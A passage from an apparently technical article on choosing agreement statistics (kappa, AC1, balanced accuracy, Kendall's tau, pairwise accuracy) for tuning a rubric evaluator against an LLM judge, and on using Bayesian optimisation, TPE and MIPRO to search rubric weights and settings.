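| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
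| Balanced accuracy | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the "kappa paradox", but in the first column kappa is the more useful statistic. The evaluator passed all five outputs that the judge failed, so it is useless for filtering out bad outputs.

The paradox causes more trouble when nearly everything deserves the same rating. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of information extracted from court decisions, two annotators gave identical ratings for the form of summaries in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. The paper prefers AC2, the version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered ratings. For two labels, AC1 replaces $P_e$ with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average pass rate of the two raters. This keeps AC1 high when one label dominates, but as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, the "chance" baseline is always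 a modelling choice, and substituting AC1 for kappa changes what the number measures. Treating AC1 as a repaired kappa is dangerous because a gate that misses every failure can still have an AC1 of 0.89. If both raters pass everything, kappa is undefined, because there is no variation from which to estimate agreement beyond chance.

Another weakness of kappa as a tuning objective is that it depends on the judge's pass rate as well as the evaluator's error rates. If the evaluator agrees with 90% of the judge's passes and 90% of its fails, kappa is 0.80 when the judge passes half of the outputs but 0.43 when it passes 95%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to kappa for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy*. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the agreement rates on passes and on fails, or the equivalent Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. J is also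 the fraction of a true difference in pass rates that the evaluator will measure on average. If the true pass rates of two systems differ by 10 points and J is 0.8, the measured rates will differ by 8 points on average.

Collot and colleagues argued that correcting for chance makes no sense when judges are measured against labels known to be correct. The argument also applies to tuning a rubric to agree with a judge, because the judge's verdict is the target by definition.

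Their recommendation depends on an unstated judgement about how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm. In one case, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from these counts), but Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because it has higher balanced accuracy. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation about eleven times as heavily, because this dataset has about eleven harmless responses for each harmful one. A team that knows how bad each error is for its own application should use those weights in the objective instead.

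### Ties between a coarse rubric and a fine scale

Three criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, produce only seven possible totals under equal weights, so a rubric evaluator often gives different outputs the same score. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found that three judge models scoring from 0 to 100 used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and mostly used multiples of five. Because the judges used those values so unevenly, the scale effectively had 7 to 12 levels.

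Pair-based statistics sort every pair of outputs into one of five groups. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $T_s$ count the pairs tied only in the evaluator's scores, $T_J$ those tied only in the judge's, and $T_{sJ}$ those tied in both. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_s)(C + D + T_J)}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{C + T_{sJ}}{C + D + T_s + T_J + T_{sJ}}.$$

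The second formula is pairwise accuracy with ties, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed. Tau-a, an older version of Kendall's statistic, divides $C - D$ by the total number of pairs.

In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the target ranks three outputs a, b and c in that order, and a pass-or-fail scorer passes only a and b. Tau-b is 0.82 and tau-a is 0.67. Tau-b is higher because its denominator shrinks when the scorer ties outputs, which partly offsets the penalty for the tie. But the scorer can't separate the best two outputs, so a team using it to choose one would pick the best only half the time.

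The same thing happened on real data. Gondara and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 15,406 responses and compared the results with GPT-4's scores, so these figures measure agreement between models:

| DeepSeek's scoring format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top choice was also GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |

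Tau-b ranks the formats in the reverse order of the other two measures. A search that maximised tau-b and could choose the aggregation rule might therefore select a veto or a minimum, both of which create many ties, and produce an evaluator that is worse at picking the best output.

When the judge's scores contain many ties, tau-b has the opposite fault. Deutsch and colleagues take target scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and compare two sets of predictions. The first, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, gives different scores to the four tied outputs and gets six pairs wrong. Tau-b is nearly the same for both sets (0.78 and 0.77), but pairwise accuracy is much lower for the second (0.60, against 0.93 for the first).

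Pairwise accuracy penalises evaluators that almost never produce exact ties. To address this, Deutsch and colleagues use tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The threshold is another setting to tune, and it may not transfer to other data. On English–German translations, a threshold chosen on one year's data lost about 2% of the accuracy on another year's. On Chinese–English, it transferred poorly, probably because 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the other.

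Pairwise accuracy can also overstate the benefit of tuning the weights. If the judge rarely ties, almost every tie in the evaluator's scores counts as an error, whereas breaking those ties at random would get about half of them right. With equal weights, the three-criterion rubric has seven possible totals. Unequal weights allow as many as 27, which can reduce ties, so accuracy may rise even if the weights are arbitrary. Adding tiny random numbers to the equally weighted scores gives a fairer baseline.

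Averaging tau-b over prompts creates another loophole. Tau-b is undefined for a prompt if either rater gives all the responses the same score, and in practice people leave such prompts out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that rounding a metric's scores into a few bins raised its average correlation with human ratings by a large margin, because the rounding removed difficult cases from the average. An optimiser could raise its average the same way, so each trial should record how many prompts were included.

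Some ties in the target can be avoided if the judge model's probability for each score is available. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the expected score instead of the most likely one. For example, suppose a judge gives two answers a 70% chance of a 4, with the remaining 30% on a 5 for the first answer and on a 3 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.3 and 3.7. Using expected scores changes the target, so a team should adopt them before the search starts.

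### Single outputs, prompts and systems

Salinas and colleagues used item-level agreement in their search. This can differ widely from system-level agreement, which compares rankings of systems by average score. Averaging cancels errors that are unrelated to the system, but leaves any tendency to favour one system over another.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five LLM judges with human voters on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an item-level kappa of only 0.27, but its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.89 (Kendall's tau). For GPT-6 Luna, kappa was 0.05 and tau was 0.17. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did, and averaging does not remove that kind of error. Kappa was low partly because each pair had only one human vote.

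High system-level agreement can also be easy to achieve. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges marked models' answers to legal tasks for magistrates, and their rankings of the models agreed closely, with an average tau of 0.91 between judges. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of widely different quality raises the correlation, even if a judge can't separate the best few. This matters because teams mostly want to compare close competitors or two versions of one product.

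For tuning, item-level agreement is the better objective even if the final purpose is to rank systems. Salinas and colleagues found that system-level agreement is noisier, and it is also too coarse to guide a search. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so without ties tau can take just 37 values, and many weightings will share the same value.

An evaluator tuned for item-level agreement still needs a system-level check. In *METAMETRICS-MT*, Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues (2024) tuned a weighted combination of translation metrics to maximise Kendall's tau with human ratings of single translations. Among the reference-based metrics in a shared competition, it ranked first at the item level (0.596, against 0.586 for the next) but third at the system level (0.853, against 0.862 for the best). The gaps are small, though Anugraha and colleagues suggest that a different weighting could improve the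 system-level result.

Teams often overlook agreement among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but at only 0.27 once each prompt's average was subtracted. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the overall correlation largely reflected both sets of scores rising and falling with the prompt. If a team will use its rubric evaluator to choose among responses to the same prompt, the tuning objective should compare responses only within each prompt.

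### Matching the statistic to the use

To rank systems, a team can maximise tau-a or pairwise accuracy on single outputs and confirm the system ranking on held-out data. To accept or reject outputs at a threshold, it should measure agreement at that threshold, using balanced accuracy or an error rate weighted by how serious each kind of error is. To replace the judge's score, as on a dashboard with a history of judge scores, it needs a statistic that penalises differences in offset and spread. Lin's concordance suits continuous scores, quadratic weighted kappa suits whole-number ratings, and mean absolute error measures the remaining gap.

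If a team optimises one of the scale-free statistics and then applies a threshold, the evaluator and the judge can disagree about which outputs pass. In the four-output example, every correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 4 the judge passes two outputs and the evaluator only one. Adding 1 to the evaluator's scores makes the two sets identical, but it doesn't change any correlation, so a search that maximises correlation won't favour this correction.

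Anugraha and colleagues' search gave three metrics weights of 1.00, 0.21 and 0.27. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, so the combined score runs from 0 to 1.48. They did not rescale it because rescaling does not affect a correlation. The wider range is also harmless for ranking translations. But someone who used 0.8 as a pass mark, thinking the maximum was 1, would accept translations that earned only 54% of the available points.

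Dividing by 1.48 would restore the range but would not make the scores match another rater's. To match the judge's scores, the team has to fit a conversion from evaluator scores to judge scores on the tuning set. Linear regression can do this, but it compresses the scores. Suppose the judge's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's, also normal, correlate with them at 0.6. With a pass mark of 4, the judge passes 16% of outputs, but the evaluator passes only about 5% after regression. Matching the mean and standard deviation instead restores the 16% but increases the average squared error. If only the pass/fail verdict matters, it is simpler to leave the scores alone and choose the cut-off that gives the best agreement on the tuning set.

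Even on a fixed scale, overall agreement and agreement at a threshold can move in opposite directions. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial for an evaluation toolkit, revises the rubric in a judge's prompt and compares the judge's scores with expert ratings of 24 held-out summaries. After the revision, mean absolute error fell from 0.127 to 0.103 and Spearman's correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.896, but kappa at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.830 to 0.655, entirely because the judge wrongly passed two more summaries. With only 24 items, this could easily be chance, but it is a good reason to recheck the threshold after every change to a rubric.

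No single statistic reveals every kind of failure, so it makes sense to optimise one and report several. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports several when comparing judges with human graders. It uses correlations to measure agreement on ordering, mean absolute error to detect a judge that is uniformly too strict, and kappa to measure agreement on pass or fail.

### Intervals and reporting

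An agreement figure from a few hundred outputs is an estimate, and the bootstrap is the usual way to find its margin of error. It draws $n$ outputs at random from the held-out set, with replacement, keeping each output's evaluator and judge scores together, then recalculates the statistic. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the evenly split verdicts above, with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80, the interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.92 with 100 outputs and about 0.75 to 0.85 with 500.

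Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, as do criterion scores for the same answer, so resampling them separately makes the interval too narrow. Landesberg resampled whole prompts for this reason. Rao and Callison-Burch had 819 criterion decisions on students' chemistry answers, but each answer contributed several, so they did not treat an interval that assumed 819 independent decisions as valid.

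To compare tuned weights with equal weights, the program should calculate both agreement figures on each resample and record the difference. Both evaluators use the same outputs and judge scores, so much of the random variation cancels in the difference. Overlapping intervals for the separate figures therefore don't show that the evaluators are equally good.

The bootstrap described here accounts only for variation in which outputs were sampled. It leaves out the variation from rerunning the judge, and it can't correct for picking the best of 100 trials on the same data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to state which sources of randomness an interval includes, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that existing evaluations typically give a judge's estimate of accuracy without any interval.

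Other recent advice is to report raw agreement alongside kappa, to help readers tell real inconsistency from the effect of a dominant label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both, together with Krippendorff's alpha, because almost every verdict in some of its settings is "no". Gondara and colleagues also recommend reporting the exact scoring format and the probability of a tie. For a tuned rubric evaluator, it would also be useful to report the judge's pass rate and the result of always giving the same answer, which take almost no extra work to compute.

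### Fixed cut-offs such as kappa 0.6

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Such figures go back to Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled the range from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fixing a cut-off in advance helps a team decide whether an evaluator is good enough to use, and stops them from lowering their standards after seeing the results. Han and Kim, for example, registered thresholds before they ran their judges. They predicted a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' and the voters' rankings, but the result was 0.67 and they had to report that the prediction had failed.

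There is much less reason to choose 0.6 in particular. Labels for kappa values are inconsistent, even within one paper: *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) says that a kappa above 0.6 indicates "almost perfect" agreement, then describes its own kappa of 0.68 as substantial. The choice of coefficient can also determine whether a result passes 0.6. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators' yes-or-no answers had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85, because "yes" was rare. As the earlier example showed, an evaluator with the same error rates can score 0.80 on one set of outputs and 0.43 on another. A threshold of 0.6 would also have rejected Claude Haiku 4.5 in Han and Kim's study, although its ranking of the systems was close to the human one.

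A benchmark from the same task is easier to defend. *Judge's Verdict*, for example, uses the agreement among human raters, and the judges that passed its test had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. For a rubric evaluator tuned to an LLM judge, a similar benchmark is the agreement between two runs of the judge. The tuned evaluator should at least agree with the judge better than an equally weighted rubric does.

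A team that wants a fixed cut-off should apply it to the lower end of the interval. A kappa of 0.65 on 100 evenly split verdicts has an interval of about 0.50 to 0.80, so the true value could be below 0.6. Ruling that out at the same kappa would take around 900 verdicts.

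## How Bayesian optimisation searches for weights and settings

Bayesian optimisation suits objectives that are slow to evaluate and provide no gradient. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes its use for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate. Regrading 500 outputs on eight criteria falls in that range, at about 14 minutes per trial. Reweighting stored scores takes a fraction of a second, so choosing those trials carefully saves little time. Weights are still the clearest example, and a search over prompts or grading models follows the same steps.

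### From the first trials to a prediction

The search chooses its first trials without a model, because there are no results to fit one to yet. Optuna, a widely used Python library, runs 10 random trials first by default. Other programs use a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws. Drawing each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing by the total produces too many nearly equal weightings, whereas drawing the weights from an exponential distribution before dividing covers the possible weightings evenly. It also makes sense to include equal weights and regression weights among the first trials, as baselines to beat.

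Next, the program fits the surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process. This treats the agreement values at any set of settings as jointly normal random variables. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the agreement at settings $x$ and at settings $x'$. A common choice is the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \nu^2\left(1 + r + \tfrac{1}{3}r^2\right)e^{-r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{5\sum_d \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}}.$$

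Here $\nu$ is the standard deviation of agreement before any trials. Each setting $d$ has a length scale $\ell_d$, which is roughly how far the setting must change to make a real difference to agreement. A setting with a very long length scale hardly matters. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) recommends this kernel over the squared exponential, which gives functions that are "unrealistically smooth".

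Suppose $N$ trials have produced the agreement values $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$, and let $\mu$ be the mean assumed beforehand. The surrogate's predicted mean and variance at new settings $x$ are

$$m(x) = \mu + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - \mu), \qquad s^2(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the covariances between the trials, the vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the covariances between $x$ and each trial, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one trial. For example, suppose $\mu = 0.50$, $\nu = 0.10$, $\sigma = 0.02$, and the only trial so far gave an agreement of 0.60.

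| Distance from the trial | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.596 | 0.020 |
| One length scale | 0.550 | 0.086 |
| Three length scales | 0.503 | 0.100 |

Far from the trial, the prediction returns to the starting assumptions.

The program usually estimates the length scales, $\nu$, and $\sigma$ by choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. After a dozen trials, quite different values may fit about equally well. *An Entropy Search Portfolio for Bayesian Optimization* (2014) therefore averages over ten sampled sets of values instead of relying on the best fit.

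The right value of $\sigma$ depends on what a trial does. If a trial makes new model calls at a non-zero temperature, or grades a random part of the tuning set, repeating it will give a different agreement. Reweighting stored scores gives the same agreement every time, so $\sigma$ can be close to zero. $\sigma$ doesn't account for the possibility that the tuning set is unrepresentative, which rerunning trials on the same outputs can't reveal.

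### Choosing the next trial

An acquisition function converts $m$ and $s$ into a single value for each candidate. The best known is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best agreement so far, $f$, counting any shortfall as zero. For a normal prediction it is

$$\mathrm{EI} = (m - f)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m - f}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best agreement so far is 0.62 and there are two candidates.

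| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| $z$ | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 0.62 | 84% | 37% |
| Expected improvement | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The program tries B next, although B will probably score below 0.62. When B does beat 0.62, the average gain is 0.041, compared with 0.013 for A. If B's standard deviation were 0.04, its expected improvement would drop to 0.008 and the program would try A first.

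Other acquisition functions use the same predictions differently. Probability of improvement depends only on the chance of beating $f$, so it selects A. An upper confidence bound of $m + 2s$ is 0.65 for A and 0.72 for B, so it selects B.

*Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) explains that expected improvement originally assumed measurements without noise, and under that assumption it is zero at any point already tried. With noisy trials, the highest result is probably partly luck, so it is too high to use as $f$. Frazier derives a version for noisy evaluations. A simpler remedy is to set $f$ to the highest predicted mean among the settings tried so far.

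Finding the candidate with the highest expected improvement requires no model calls, so the program can check thousands of candidates and refine the best with gradient ascent. It then runs the chosen trial, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the largest expected improvement is too small to matter.

Several trials can run at once if the program chooses them as a batch. Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues (2019) did this in *Metric-Optimized Example Weights*, where they tuned weights on training examples rather than rubric criteria. They chose the first trial in each batch by the upper end of the surrogate's prediction interval. Before choosing the second, they refitted the surrogate as if the first had returned the lower end of its interval, which discouraged near-duplicates. In one experiment, they tested 200 candidates in ten batches.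 If each trial takes 14 minutes, running 100 trials in ten batches would take under two and a half hours instead of about a day, provided the model's provider allows that many calls at once.

### Weights that sum to one

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves Kendall's tau and Pearson's correlation unchanged, so weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do as well as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the search uses raw weights, the surrogate model needs extra trials to capture the fact that their overall scale doesn't affect agreement. Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes the scale and makes those trials unnecessary.

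*BORA* (2022), a method for allocating resources, points out that normalising can map different raw points with different results to the same point, so the data look noisy even if the objective isn't. This problem affects Lin's concordance and mean absolute error, but not correlations. For those two measures, the search can still use normalised weights if each trial first fits a conversion from the evaluator's scores to the judge's.

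Most optimisers expect settings that vary independently, which weights with a fixed sum can't do. One solution is to search over the logarithms of the ratios to the last weight:

$$z_k = \log\frac{w_k}{w_K}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{1 + \sum_{j<K} e^{z_j}} \quad (k < K).$$

Any values of $z$ give positive weights that sum to one. *tidyHEBO* (2026) uses this method for mixtures of ingredients and limits each $z_k$ to between −2 and 2. With eight criteria, that limit would cap the last criterion's weight at 51% and any other's at 80%. A team that expects accuracy to carry most of the weight can list it anywhere but last, or widen the range.

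Log-ratios can never make a weight exactly zero. This matters because a criterion with zero weight can be dropped, along with its grading calls. Pavesi, Candelieri and Jaquier (2026), in *Information Theoretic Bayesian Optimization over the Probability Simplex*, instead take the square root of each weight, which allows zeros. Because the weights sum to one, their square roots lie on a sphere, and the Gaussian process measures distances along it. On the square-root scale, raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 is a much larger step (0.1) than raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 (0.007).

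Pavesi and colleagues compared four methods over 25 runs each. In a search for the strongest concrete mix, the best mixes tended to leave out some ingredients. The two methods that searched on the sphere reached median strengths of 88 and 104 megapascals, compared with 66 for a method that couldn't set a proportion to zero and 68 for an ordinary search over the raw proportions. In a task much closer to weighting a rubric, combining eight simple classifiers, all four methods had median losses between 0.369 and 0.396. The square-root transform with an ordinary kernel had the lowest loss, so a specialised kernel for the sphere is probably unnecessary for a rubric of this size.

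Negative weights, which Rao and Callison-Burch use as penalties for errors, require normalising by the sum of the absolute values instead of the plain sum. Dividing by the plain sum reverses the ranking when that sum is negative, as with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.1. For a yes-or-no criterion, it is often easier to replace "contains errors" with "is free of errors" and require a positive weight. The two versions rank outputs identically unless the evaluator cuts scores off at zero. Fixing the signs in advance also prevents the search from rewarding errors because of a chance pattern in the tuning set.

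### Objectives that move in steps

Rank statistics change only when two outputs swap places or enter or leave a tie. In the refund example, answers A and B swap when accuracy's share of the weight passes one half, so raising the share from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't affect their order. With 500 outputs there are 124,750 pairs, so one swap changes tau by about 0.000016, which is too small to notice. With 20 outputs, one swap changes it by about 0.01.

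Coarse criterion scores make the steps larger because many pairs swap order together. Suppose one output leads by half a point on accuracy, the other leads by half a point on completeness, and their tone scores are equal. Every such pair swaps when the accuracy and completeness weights cross. There can also be a jump when a weight moves away from zero. If tone has no weight, outputs that differ only in tone are tied, but a weight of 0.001 separates them all.

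Tau changes in steps as the weights change, and its gradient is zero between steps, so gradient methods can't maximise it directly. Bayesian optimisation needs only the value of the objective. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) used it with a Gaussian process to maximise tau with human ratings. Keeping the noise level $\sigma$ slightly above zero helps even when trials are exactly repeatable, because the surrogate then smooths over the steps instead of fitting each one.

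### Mixed settings and the Parzen estimator

Some settings are categories, such as the grading model or the aggregation rule. Others apply only under certain conditions, such as the cut-off for a veto, which is not used if the rule is a weighted sum. A standard Gaussian process needs a distance between any two configurations, and there is no obvious way to define one for either kind of setting.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Optuna uses by default, avoids this by modelling where good trials lie instead of predicting their agreement. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains the steps. The program sorts the trials by result and puts the best share, 10% in Optuna, into one group and the rest into another. The better group never exceeds 25 trials. It then estimates a probability density for each group by placing a small bump on every trial and adding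 a broad prior that keeps untested settings possible. Finally, it draws candidates from the better group's density, $p_{\text{good}}$, and runs the one with the highest ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{rest}}(x)}.$$

For a categorical setting with $C$ options, each trial gives a share $1 - b$ of its weight to its own option and divides the remaining $b$ equally among the others. Suppose 40 trials have tested three aggregation rules. Three of the best four trials used a weighted sum and one used a veto, and the other 36 were split evenly among the three rules. If $b = 0.2$ and every trial and the prior have equal weight, the ratios are as follows.

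| Rule | Density in the best 4 | Density in the other 36 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.70 |
| Veto | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The search favours the weighted sum but can still choose the other rules. Optuna's numbers would differ slightly because it gives less weight to older trials in the larger group.

Watanabe notes that ranking candidates by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by probability of improvement, where improvement means beating the cutoff that separates the better group from the rest. TPE therefore tends to search near settings that have already worked.

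By default, Optuna estimates a separate density for each setting, which ignores how settings combine. This suits weights poorly, because the effect of a high weight on tone depends on the weight on accuracy. The option `multivariate=True` models the settings jointly, and `group=True` extends this to conditional settings. Watanabe tested 1,024 combinations of TPE's options on 51 problems and found that the joint model was usually better, though it made little difference on one group of machine-learning benchmarks.

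TPE is also faster. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of trials, while a Gaussian process's grows with the cube of that number, according to *BORE* (2021). This makes no practical difference at 100 trials, especially if each takes minutes. A Gaussian process is a reasonable first choice for a search over weights alone, but TPE is easier to set up correctly when the search includes several categories or conditional settings.

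### MIPRO's search over prompts

MIPRO, an optimiser in the DSPy library, applies TPE to prompts. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for programs that make several model calls, but it also works with a single grading prompt. MIPRO first runs the program on training examples and saves successful runs as possible worked examples. A language model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of those worked examples. TPE searches combinations of instructions and sets of worked examples, treating each choice as a categorical setting.

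To save money, each trial scores its combination on a small random batch. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the combination with the highest average score so far and scores it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination with the best score on the full set, so that none is chosen just because of a lucky batch.

With Llama-3-8B as the model, MIPRO did best on five of seven tasks. This is weak evidence for the value of the Bayesian search, because MIPRO tuned both instructions and worked examples, while the random-search baseline tuned only worked examples. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on three tasks, with both methods tuning only worked examples. Bayesian search scored 77.4 against random search's 75.4 on logic puzzles, 46.2 against 45.8 on answering questions, and 37.6 against 37.2 on finding evidence for claims. Only the difference on logic puzzles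 was statistically significant.

*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) used MIPRO for a task closer to grading. The model had to decide whether one concept, such as verbal communication, is essential to another, such as mentoring. The target was labels that human annotators had discussed and agreed on. The 963 examples were split equally between writing instructions, choosing among them and testing. Each trial used 25 examples, with a full check after every ten trials.

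With a handwritten prompt of about ten lines, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.35. MIPRO's prompt, which was about 40 lines long, raised it to 0.73. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the score rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. Itoku and colleagues did not test a random choice among MIPRO's candidates, so much of the gain may have come from the longer instructions.

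A team could use MIPRO to match an LLM judge by making agreement with the judge the objective. But MIPRO averages a score for each example, while tau and kappa are calculated from a whole set of outputs. On a batch of 25, tau is also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 between two unrelated sets of scores, and kappa can be undefined. It is simpler to score each output by how close the evaluator's score is to the judge's, and to calculate tau or kappa only in the full checks.

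MIPRO also writes all its candidates before the search begins, so it can't use the results to write better ones. The searches by Acharya and colleagues and by Pu and colleagues do rewrite the rubric as they run. Pu and colleagues' predictive model also learns from edits that the search rejects.

### Searching for agreement and low cost together

The configuration with the highest agreement may be too expensive to use. A team could maximise agreement minus a penalty for cost, but it would have to decide in advance how much extra cost a gain in agreement justifies. Multi-objective optimisation instead searches for the Pareto set, which contains every configuration that no other configuration beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other. The team can then choose from this set after the search.

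The search needs a single number to improve, usually hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the Pareto set covers, measured from a reference point that marks the worst acceptable result. Suppose a team won't accept agreement below 0.40 or a cost above $20 per 1,000 outputs, and has found two configurations, one with agreement of 0.60 at $5 and another with 0.70 at $15. Together they cover an area of 3.50. A new configuration with 0.66 at $8 would raise this to 3.92, while one with 0.58 at $9 would add nothing because the first configuration dominates it. The acquisition function estimates how much each candidate can be expected to increase this area, as expected improvement does for a single objective.

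*Faster, Cheaper, Better* (Barker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used this method to tune retrieval pipelines, in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from documents. It had four objectives: cost, response time, safety (whether the passages support the answer) and helpfulness. The seven settings were the language model, its temperature, the model that encodes text for retrieval, the size, number and overlap of the passages, and a relevance threshold. The search had to keep the overlap smaller than the passage.

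Their acquisition function was qLogNEHVI, where "NEHVI" stands for noisy expected hypervolume improvement. The "q" means it can choose several trials at once, and "Log" means it uses logarithms, which keeps very small improvements numerically usable. Unlike the noiseless version, it accounts for uncertainty about which tested configurations really belong to the Pareto set.

Barker and colleagues ran each search for 50 trials, the first 20 from a Sobol sequence, and repeated it with five random seeds. They tuned on 30 synthetic questions about an accounting handbook and tested on 20 others. For a medical task, they used 43 questions for tuning and another 43 for testing. On both tasks, qLogNEHVI reached a higher hypervolume than the noiseless version, and both beat random and Sobol sampling. The advantage appeared after trial 20, when the acquisition function began choosing the trials.

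| Configuration | Safety (0–100) | Helpfulness (0–100) | Cost per million questions | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, safest | 98.1 | 61.3 | $585 | 12.4 |
| Accounting, cheapest | 81.6 | 56.8 | $91 | 12.8 |
| Medical, safest | 91.5 | 64.8 | $1,010 | 17.0 |
| Medical, cheapest | 60.9 | 57.8 | $93 | 12.4 |

Barker and colleagues conclude that large savings are possible with little loss of safety or helpfulness. Their cheapest configurations don't support this, especially on the medical questions, where safety fell by 30.6 points. The test results may also overstate performance, because the procedure picked the best configurations using their scores on the test questions. Four of the six researchers worked for Trustwise, whose software produced the safety and helpfulness scores. Still, every search method was scored the same way, so the comparison between methods is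 more convincing than the individual figures.

For a rubric evaluator, the two obvious objectives are agreement with the target judge and cost per output. The Pareto set would show, for example, how much using a cheaper grading model or dropping a criterion reduces agreement. No configuration in the retrieval study was best on both tasks, so reusing a tuned rubric on a new task without checking it would be risky.

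### How many weights the method can handle

Frazier's tutorial puts the practical limit for Bayesian optimisation at about 20 dimensions. The search gets harder as dimensions are added because points are farther apart. In a cube with sides of length 1, two random points are typically about 1.2 apart in 8 dimensions and 4.1 apart in 100. If every length scale is 1, the Matérn kernel gives a correlation between the agreement values at two such points of 0.44 in 8 dimensions and 0.004 in 100. In 100 dimensions, a trial therefore has almost no effect on the surrogate's predictions for the rest of the space.

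*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) offers a simple remedy, which is to assume length scales proportional to $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With this change, standard Bayesian optimisation beat more complicated methods on several high-dimensional tasks. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) identified a related fault in the fitting step, where length scales that start too short never move because the gradient used to adjust them vanishes. An older program may therefore fail on a long rubric only because of its default settings.

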